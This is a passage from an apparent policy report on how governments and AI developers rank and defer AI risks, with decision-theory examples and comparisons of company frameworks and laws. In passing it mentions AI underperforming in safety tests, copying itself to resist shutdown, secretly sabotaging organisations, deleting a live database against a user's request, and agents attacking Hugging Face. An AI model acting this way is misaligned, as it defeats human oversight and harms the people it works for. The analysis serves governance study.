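Waiting for more evidence also makes more sense when harm is easy to correct. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend what they call "observe and mitigate". Developers release a technology in stages, use monitoring and incident reports to find harms, and then add stricter measures against them. This suits a customer-service chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong price, because the company can refund customers and correct the system. Shah and colleagues reject the approach for incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, because waiting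 to observe one would mean letting that harm happen.

The table applies three of these considerations to the four cases from the first section. The entries are judgements because nobody has measured these times.

| | Impersonation fraud | Loss of entry-level work | AI-aided biological attack | Loss of human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time of safeguards | Weeks or months for payment checks | Years for new training routes | Months for filters on models, years for laws and vaccines | Unknown, because the main research problems remain open |
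| Warning before the worst harm | Constant, from reported cases | Long, from employment statistics | Possibly none apart from capability tests | Possibly some, from lesser failures |
| Effect of delay on safeguards | Small, though more victims lose money | Moderate, as experienced workers retire | Large once the weights of a capable model are public | Large if AI systems already run essential services |

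The case for acting on incomplete evidence is strongest for biological attack and loss of control, where the worst harm is irreversible. Fraud deserves prompt action because the evidence is already good enough. The loss of entry-level work falls in between. A government has time to watch what happens, but if it waits until the damage is obvious to start designing training routes, they will open years too late.

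### The value of waiting

A simple calculation can weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it might prevent. Suppose a risk has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and a safeguard that costs 10 units would prevent 800 units of harm if it is. An agency that acts now gains an average of 0.05 × 800 − 10 = 30 units.

The agency could instead wait a year, learn whether the risk is real, and pay for the safeguard only if it is. It would then have a 5 per cent chance of gaining 790, which is worth 39.5 on average. This is 9.5 more than acting now, because the agency would have a 95 per cent chance of saving the cost of 10.

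But the harm might happen during that year, or the safeguard might stop working. If q is the chance that the delay makes the safeguard useless, waiting is worth 39.5 × (1 − q). This is more than 30 only if q is below about 24 per cent.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if q is zero | Waiting is better if q is below |
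|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 39.5 | 24% |
| The safeguard costs 1 | 39 | 39.95 | 2% |
| The safeguard costs 30 | 10 | 38.5 | 74% |
| The risk has a 20% chance of being real | 150 | 158 | 5% |
| The year's research gives an unreliable answer | 30 | 30.65 | 2% |
| The agency can cancel after a year and save 8 of the 10 | 37.6 | 39.5 | 5% |

Cheap safeguards are rarely worth delaying, because waiting saves so little. Expensive ones are often worth delaying, even when the delay is quite likely to make them useless. A safeguard that the agency can cancel is, like a cheap one, rarely worth delaying, which is a good argument for laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

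The unreliable answer in the fifth row comes from research that misses one in five real risks and raises a false alarm about one in ten risks that aren't real. Errors at these rates remove nearly all the value of waiting, and many tests of AI are probably less reliable than this. An agency that says "we need more research" should therefore be able to say how reliable that research will be.

The agency could also prepare while it waits. Suppose q is 50 per cent, so that waiting is worth only about 20. The agency could spend 2 units on drafting a law and training inspectors, which would reduce q to 10 per cent. Waiting would then be worth 39.5 × 0.9 − 2, or about 33.6, which is better than acting at once. Shah and colleagues use a similar idea in their research. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers could quickly add to today's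 kinds of AI systems.

### Rules for unknown probabilities

The calculation needs a probability that the risk is real and a value for q. Sometimes nobody can estimate either with confidence, and several rules are meant to work without them.

The best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form, found in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The main objection is that this gives little guidance, because hardly anyone demands full certainty and the principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It is also hard to tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the harm is.

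In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until the people behind it show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, including caution. A ban on new AI models might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a treatment that would save many lives, so nobody can show that the ban is safe. Defenders reply that the principle should cover only catastrophic and irreversible harms. This reduces the problem, but critics can still imagine a catastrophe, such as a natural pandemic, that only better AI would have stopped.

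Two other rules compare the possible results of each option. Suppose a risk would do 1,000 units of harm if it is real and nobody acts. A government can do nothing, require companies to report on their models, require safeguards, or ban the models. The losses in the table include the cost of the measure and any harm that remains.

| Option | Loss if the risk is real | Loss if it isn't | Largest regret |
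|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 700 |
| Require reports | 520 | 100 | 220 |
| Require safeguards | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Ban the models | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A government that minimises its worst possible loss chooses the ban, because it can then never lose more than 300. The main objection is that this rule ignores likelihood even when people know something about it. The government would choose the ban even if it knew the risk had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real, although doing nothing has the lowest average loss whenever that chance is below about 17 per cent.

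An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss the government could have had if it had known the truth. If the risk is real, the ban would have been best, so requiring safeguards has a regret of 400 − 300, or 100. If the risk isn't real, doing nothing would have been best, and requiring safeguards has a regret of 200. A government that minimises its largest regret therefore requires safeguards. This result is more moderate, and the rule counts wasted effort as well as harm.

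Minimising regret also ignores likelihood, but the main objection to it is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. If a court declared the ban unlawful, the smallest possible loss from a real risk would rise from 300 to 400. The largest regret from requiring reports would fall to 120, while that from requiring safeguards would stay at 200. The government would switch from safeguards to reports, even though it had never intended to ban anything.

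People also draw opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no past data to check such estimates against, so governments shouldn't act on them. Someone who accepts the strong precautionary principle could agree about the estimates and conclude that governments should stop the technology. The unknown probability supports neither conclusion until someone decides which side has to prove its case.

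### Google DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

Shah and colleagues use a different method that also avoids estimating probabilities. They ask whether foreseeable improvements in AI could produce the ability behind a severe risk. If so, they propose starting research and safeguards now. If not, they defer work on the risk until there is more evidence, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how the ability will arise, and because the evidence may show that the worry was unfounded.

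They plan for AI that at least matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore cover people who misuse AI for cyberattacks, AI agents that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research by doing the work of human researchers. They defer risks from AI that edits its own weights, from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and from "goal drift", in which an AI system's aims change as it reasons or learns during use.

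Superintelligence comes later in this order, even though it may be the most dangerous item on either list, because nobody knows which abilities it would have or what safeguards those abilities would require. In terms of the earlier calculation, Shah and colleagues expect to learn a lot by waiting and expect q to be small.

That expectation depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that AI's general abilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The other is that safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research. Suppose a deferred ability becomes foreseeable two generations of models before it arrives, and a safeguard takes 12 months to develop. With nine months between generations, researchers have 18 months, which is enough. If AI speeds up research and cuts that gap to three months, they have only six, and the safeguard will be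 late unless they develop it twice as fast. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to speed up safety research for this reason, but they concede that nobody can predict whether AI will help safety research as much as it helps the research that makes AI more capable.

The rule also works only if someone keeps checking the deferred risks. Shah and colleagues deferred goal drift partly because AI systems seemed far behind people at learning new concepts on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version. This makes one reason for deferring goal drift much weaker, though it doesn't show that goal drift is near.

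Shah and colleagues also leave out structural risks, in which harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one is at fault. They do so even though these risks are foreseeable, because reducing them often takes new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create by itself. This is a reasonable limit for a company's research plan, but a government that copied the plan would miss structural risks such as gradual loss of control.

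### How much evidence should a government demand?

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, he argued that rules should rest on empirical evidence and science. In an article that year, 17 researchers similarly asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy".

Casper and colleagues think such standards can lead governments to neglect whole classes of risk, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory than effects on society, and harms with precedents than new ones. Many also depend on money from the companies that new rules would affect. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers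 had company ties that their article did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues draw a historical warning from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are strikingly similar, but people who are right to ask for more evidence use much the same words as people who are stalling.

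Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at Newsom's request after the veto, defend evidence-based policy by counting models, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as recorded harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. They also ask policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Focusing on marginal risk can reverse a decision. If attackers could do 700 of the 800 units of harm in the earlier example without AI, a safeguard on AI models would prevent at most 100, and acting now would lose 5 units on average instead of gaining 30.

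Their history of tobacco is more detailed and supports a narrower lesson, that companies may stress uncertainty in public even when their own research has found a danger. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers, and the industry's own research confirmed the danger. Companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and the first warning on American cigarette packets came only in 1966. Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a report for their trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

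In both industries, strong evidence existed and companies obscured it. These cases are a good argument for making AI developers disclose what they know, but a weaker one for acting when nobody has strong evidence, which is closer to the situation with loss of control. The warnings in both cases also turned out to be right, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

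The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI (such as a ban on a type of model), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (such as a duty to register models). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules that produce information. Bommasani and colleagues also want rules that generate evidence. The disagreement is therefore over expensive substantive measures against severe risks. Whether to adopt these before the evidence is complete depends on how likely the harm is and how much damage a delay would do.

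### Gathering evidence as an early action

Gathering evidence is often the best first step because it usually costs little and governments can stop if it proves useless. In the calculation above, an immediate and reliable answer would be worth up to 9.5 units, almost as much as the safeguard costs. If the answer took a year and q was 10 per cent, waiting for it would still be worth about 5.6 units more than acting at once, so research would be worth doing if it cost less than that.

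Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who reveal violations. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals, and Britain and the United States one each. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have since begun introducing measures to produce evidence faster, but that it is too early to tell how useful they are.

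A legal duty to keep records of dangers matters because companies may have a reason not to write them down. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns firms against putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help someone who sues them. Without the duty, a careful company that documents its risks may be more exposed in court than a careless one.

Casper and colleagues say that registering models would require some extra paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible next to the dangers. That is probably true of registration but less true of the full list, because independent testing takes scarce experts and detailed security reports could help thieves. Reports are also useless if nobody in government can interpret them, and the United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most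 capable models.

Governments can get more from limited expertise by looking first for evidence that could change a decision. In the original example, the safeguard is worth its cost if the risk has more than a 1.25 per cent chance of being real. A study that could only lower the estimate from 5 to 3 per cent wouldn't affect whether to build it. But a study of how quickly the safeguard would become useless might show that the agency has to start at once. The panel lists the extent of the risk of biological attack as poorly understood, along with the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Research on those conditions could show which safeguards to build first. Incident reports would help much less, because the first one might describe an epidemic already under way.

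## Which risks do governments and AI developers put first?

Few governments or AI developers rank every risk. Most use a rule to select some risks for special attention and leave the rest to existing laws, other teams or no one. Ziosi and colleagues call this planning stage a key step because it determines which kinds of harm an organisation emphasises, whom it consults and how much risk it will accept.

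How an organisation defines risk can affect which risks it puts first. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that used only the ISO 31000 definition might give a lawsuit priority over an injury to someone who couldn't sue.

### OpenAI's five criteria

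OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit test for choosing risks. It covers abilities of AI models that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm;
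- measurable: tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: in at least one plausible scenario, the harm reaches the level above;
- net new: nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost and with the same kind of attacker;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

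OpenAI tracks three groups of AI abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It tests its major new models for these abilities and prepares safeguards against them.

Abilities that fail the test but could still contribute to severe harm may go on a second list, for research. This list includes a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform in safety tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, and undermine safeguards.

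A risk has to meet all five criteria to be tracked, so even a very severe risk can be left off the list if it fails one of them. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list. A nuclear attack would easily be severe enough, but much of the relevant expertise is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI also points out that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment.

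OpenAI includes AI self-improvement on its tracked list, although it isn't a harm in itself. The company is concerned that AI research could speed up until people can no longer find and reduce new dangers in time, including threats to human control. Competition between developers could have a similar effect, but it falls outside the framework because it is not an ability of a model.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where online content comes from. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations.

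The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that the need for society to act doesn't excuse the developer. He points to the top threshold in the first version of the framework, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. His objection is strongest for an ability that extreme, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything might persuade OpenAI's own staff to switch off its other safeguards.

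OpenAI has since said that the framework needs to change. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then found signs that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a "broader approach" that would go beyond the framework, partly because developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier. OpenAI promised to revise the framework but proposed no new criteria.

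OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still uses the existing framework to rate Astra as critical. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research and internal use as well as public release.

The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt one part of the selection, since it shows that a poorly understood risk can still materialise soon. In 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy on the research list because it thought its account of how the harm would happen was not mature enough for tracking. Within 15 months, its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

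### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, lists 12 developers that have published such policies. METR finds that the policies all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds suit risks that grow with a model's abilities, but they are less suited to discrimination, because a simple scoring formula can discriminate as badly as an advanced model.

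Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) selects risks mainly by severity. It covers the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately does not tie the term "catastrophic" to a legal definition. Its thresholds include:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
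- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19;
- AI that organisations rely on heavily and that could secretly sabotage them in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely;
- AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

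Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, it tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because progress there could quickly bring on the other threats and partly because AI research is easier to assess. Ease of measurement therefore influences Anthropic's priorities too, even though it is not a formal criterion.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment (AI that acts against its developers' intentions). The company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities each path requires. It includes automated research because such research, if badly managed, could reduce society's ability to deal with AI risks in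 general.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These apply to weapons and to the combined category, but not yet to cyberattacks or manipulation.

The three companies all prioritise risks from biological weapons and automated AI research, but they differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind tracks it as a possible cause of severe harm, while OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves it out. Both companies had access to the same public research on AI persuasion, so they probably differ more in their definitions and judgement than in their evidence.

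### How the law lengthened OpenAI's list

OpenAI later wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with European and Californian rules. It brings manipulation back and makes loss of control a separate category. Its severity threshold is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet this threshold but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

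The new threshold equates a death with $20 million, which is fairly close to the $13 million that US departments use. But it applies only to a "single incident", which excludes most everyday harm. Millions of separate frauds could together cost far more than $1 billion without any of them counting.

A developer may list a risk without assessing it well. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but calls its work on manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release is often more useful for manipulation than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on who spreads the messages and how, but OpenAI may find out how persuasive a model is only after millions of people have used it.

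### The European Union's tiers and code of practice

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It places strict duties on high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and the operation of essential infrastructure. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mostly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It adds no new duties for most other uses.

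There are good reasons to sort AI risks by use. The same face recognition software can unlock a phone for its owner or lead police to arrest the wrong man, and a rule about the software alone would treat both uses alike. Sorting by use also makes it easier to hold the right organisation responsible, since an employer knows that it is screening job applicants even if the software's developer doesn't.

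A general-purpose model doesn't fit into a single tier because it has many uses. The same chatbot can write a birthday poem, sort job applications or explain a laboratory method. Legislators therefore added separate duties for these models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced abilities.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Developers who use it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Relevant questions include how fast a harm could spread, whether it could set off further harms and whether anyone could reverse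 it.

In principle, this search could lead a developer to assess large-scale discrimination or the concentration of power. But the four categories in OpenAI's second framework are the same four listed in the code, so OpenAI's own search has not added any. A developer that conducts the search itself has little reason to find risks that would create more work for it. Regulators could test the procedure by asking which other risks the developer considered and why it rejected them.

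### Guidance and government institutes

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, advises organisations to deal most urgently with the risks they judge highest in their own setting. It leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable, but says they should stop developing or using a system when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. This advice covers both recorded and theoretical harms, but doesn't include a rule for choosing between them.

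NIST suggests a rough initial ranking in which AI systems that deal directly with people or learn from sensitive personal data may deserve higher priority than systems that interact only with other machines. This would put a shop's chatbot ahead of an AI system that designs molecules for an automated laboratory, even though the second could be far more dangerous. NIST does warn that systems without direct human contact can still affect safety and society, so organisations should reassess them regularly.

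Government guidance on AI risk can change for political reasons, without new evidence about harm. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

Britain and the United States also narrowed the work of their AI safety institutes that year. In February the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers also study how to keep advanced AI under human control.

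In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit emphasised "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The centre also had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that the US government considered burdensome for American companies. Like OpenAI's "measurable", the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that researchers can show in a laboratory.

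China's list includes some of the same risks and some of its own. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which an influential standards body released in September 2025. They find growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing focus on information content.

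The second version also moved towards setting priorities. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that it classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them. The new version also created a mechanism for updating the countermeasures, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

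### The four cases under three rules

The next table applies OpenAI's five criteria to the four cases from the first section. The last row follows from OpenAI's published list, and the other entries are judgements.

| | Impersonation fraud | Loss of entry-level work | AI-aided biological attack | Loss of human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Hardly, because it depends on employers | Yes | Partly |
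| Severe | Only if all frauds count together | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | Partly, because AI makes an old crime cheaper | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes for the victim | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| On the tracked list | No | No | Yes | In part, through AI self-improvement |

Fraud is excluded mainly because each case is small, and the loss of entry-level work because it is gradual and hard to test for. Changing only the severity criterion would therefore bring in fraud much more easily than job losses.

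Different rules select different cases, as the following table shows.

| | OpenAI's tracked list | EU tiers by use | UK institute's remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | No | In part | Yes |
| Loss of entry-level work | No | No | No |
| AI-aided biological attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of human control over AI | In part | No | Yes |

The EU's tiers cover some fraud because the AI Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban can apply to a scam that uses a cloned voice. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, but criminals are unlikely to comply. The tiers don't cover biological attack or loss of control, so the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models are very important for addressing those risks.

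None of the three rules makes the loss of entry-level work a priority. The EU treats employment as a high-risk area, but the duties apply to AI that recruits, monitors or dismisses workers, not to AI that an employer uses to do trainees' work instead of hiring them. Yet inequality and unemployment were among the five risks that the MIT and Queensland panel thought most likely to remain catastrophic after mitigation.

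### What the filters leave out

Requiring risks to be measurable makes it harder to prioritise those that come from social change. A test can show that a model can do a junior accountant's tasks, but not whether firms will stop hiring junior accountants, whether new jobs will replace the old ones, or who will have the experience to run the firms in 20 years. Those outcomes depend on many people's decisions, so better tests of the model would not reveal them.

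OpenAI would argue that a threshold needs a measurement, because without one a company could always claim that its latest model was below the threshold. This is a good reason to demand tests before setting a threshold, but not to pay less attention to a risk. Hiring statistics can measure job losses even though model tests can't, and developers can add evidence by studying which tasks customers give to their models.

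The research list reduces the problem because it postpones risks instead of dismissing them. But OpenAI promises only to review these risks "periodically", with no deadline. OpenAI would also pay for any extra safeguards, and its leaders have the final say over which risks require them. They can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

The "net new" criterion can exclude cases where AI makes an existing harm worse. If AI raised a country's annual fraud losses from $10 billion to $15 billion, the extra $5 billion would hurt victims as much as $5 billion lost to a new kind of crime. Under OpenAI's definition, though, a familiar harm can count as net new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or a lower cost. One of the company's cybersecurity thresholds, for example, covers AI that makes existing kinds of attack much more common.

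The criterion does have a sensible purpose: to limit tracking to marginal risk, the danger that AI adds. It also measures that risk from a fixed starting point. If each of five successive models makes attackers 20 per cent more successful, each looks like a small change from the model before it, but the fifth makes attackers about 2.5 times as successful as they were with the tools available before the first.

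AI developers may take other companies' releases into account when deciding on safeguards, and the total risk can keep rising even if each company's reasoning is correct. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

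Requiring harm to be instantaneous or irremediable excludes most cumulative risks. The justification is that slow harms give governments time to respond. The World Internet Conference likewise recommends monitoring slow harms and adjusting early. But a harm that people could reverse in theory may last for decades if nobody has the job of reversing it.

### Does anyone else deal with the omitted risks?

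Developers and security institutes defend their narrow lists by saying that other bodies or teams handle the remaining risks. They argue that a company can act only on what its own models do, and that other laws already cover discrimination and privacy. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say they have separate policies for their other risks, and Anthropic says it wants to keep its catastrophic risk policy focused on the most important measures. Dividing the work this way is sound, provided that the other body or team has the power and information to act.

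For discrimination and privacy, the defence works better in Europe than in the United States. European data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the AI Act places duties on those who supply or use AI for recruitment or credit scoring. American law also forbids discrimination, but AI often discriminates without anyone intending it, as in the health system that used past spending to measure patients' needs. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. The laws remain, and people can still sue in some areas, but a developer can't assume that an agency will step in.

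Police and banks already deal with fraud, and British banks have a strong reason to act. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, with the cost split between the sending and receiving banks. But the rule gives AI developers no reason to make voice cloning harder, so there is still a gap in what developers do to prevent fraud.

No comparable body is responsible for entry-level work. Labour ministries pay for training and publish statistics, but they seldom have the power to make firms hire beginners. Firms also have too little reason to train people who may leave. Suppose training a beginner costs $30,000 and produces $50,000 of value over a career, but half of that value goes to later employers. The firm that trains the beginner would get back only $25,000, a loss of $5,000, so it uses AI instead, even though training would have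 left society $20,000 better off. A government could correct this with a subsidy of just over $5,000 per trainee, but it first has to decide that the problem is its responsibility.

Responsibility for political manipulation has shifted between developers and governments. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it cited its work with legislators and other companies on labelling content. The EU's code of practice then made developers responsible for assessing manipulation. Electoral authorities can investigate a campaign after it appears, but only the developer can test a model's persuasive ability before release, so both have to share responsibility for this risk.

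Arrangements are weakest for competition between developers, which the MIT and Queensland panel placed among the highest risks by mean severity. Anthropic previously promised to keep the risks from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

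Anthropic would prefer outside bodies, probably regulators, to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their evidence is good enough. Competition authorities, which already oversee relations between these companies, are poorly suited to the task because they usually try to make rivals compete harder. An agreement between developers to slow down could break the laws these authorities enforce.

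## How should the order change as the risks change?

OpenAI published its five criteria in 2025, and the MIT and Queensland panel gave its ratings that autumn. By the following summer, AI models had completed simulated attacks on company networks and had got into real computer systems during tests. A ranking that was right when experts made it can be wrong a year later, so anyone who uses one needs to know what would change it and when to check.

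### What can move a risk

Greater capability raises a risk when AI gives attackers something they lacked, or when its failures can do more damage. It makes little difference to harms that simple systems already cause, such as discrimination by a scoring formula.

Wider use of AI exposes more people to its failures and can make each failure worse. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 report in which the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that a few companies supply most of the specialised chips, cloud services and models behind generative AI. If many banks rely on the same supplier for core work, one outage could disrupt them at once, even though the AI itself hasn't changed.

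Better safeguards lower a risk. In July 2025 an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform then separated development databases from live ones, which limits what a similar mistake can destroy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies, and that the probability of disaster is not fixed or random. If so, any estimate of the risk is partly a forecast of what people will do, and a high estimate may turn out wrong because it led people to adopt safeguards.

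A risk also becomes more urgent when people have less time to intervene. Suppose criminals need 40 days to exploit a newly announced software flaw, and firms take 30 days to install the fix. Most firms are then safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 5 days, the same firms are exposed for 25 days, even though they install the fix as fast as before.

### Has the risk changed, or only the estimate?

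New evidence changes an estimate without changing the risk. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year, but analysts believe it is 0.5 per cent. A new safeguard halves the true chance to 1 per cent, and in the same year a better test reveals the correct figure. The analysts' estimate has doubled even though the risk has halved, so a minister who saw only the estimates might conclude that the safeguard had failed.

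A risk may also rise at once while every estimate of it stays the same, for example if a developer publishes the weights of a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities.

One way to distinguish growth in AI capability from improvement in testing is to run each new test on older models too. If an older model passes, it already had the ability and earlier tests missed it. If only the newest model passes, capability has probably grown.

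Keeping the test conditions fixed also helps. In one set of cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, which is better for judging the present danger, though the lower limit is better for measuring a trend.

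When the estimate of a risk rises, the right response depends on whether the risk itself has grown. If it has, past years without harm are less reassuring and existing safeguards may be too weak. If only the estimate has changed, those years still count as evidence, but analysts should ask what else the old tests missed.

### Why a short assessment period hides a growing risk

Suppose risk A has a constant 1 per cent chance each year of causing a harm. Risk B could cause the same harm, but its chance starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles every year. The chance that the harm occurs at least once is 1 minus the chance that every year passes without it. Over two years, that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 for A and 1 − 0.9999 × 0.9998 for B.

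| Assessment period | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 7 years | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| 12 years | 11.4% | 36% |

A government that looks two years ahead would rate A about 66 times as likely as B. If it looked ten years ahead, it would rate B slightly more likely. B's annual chance doesn't pass A's until the eighth year, and about half of B's ten-year total comes from the tenth year alone.

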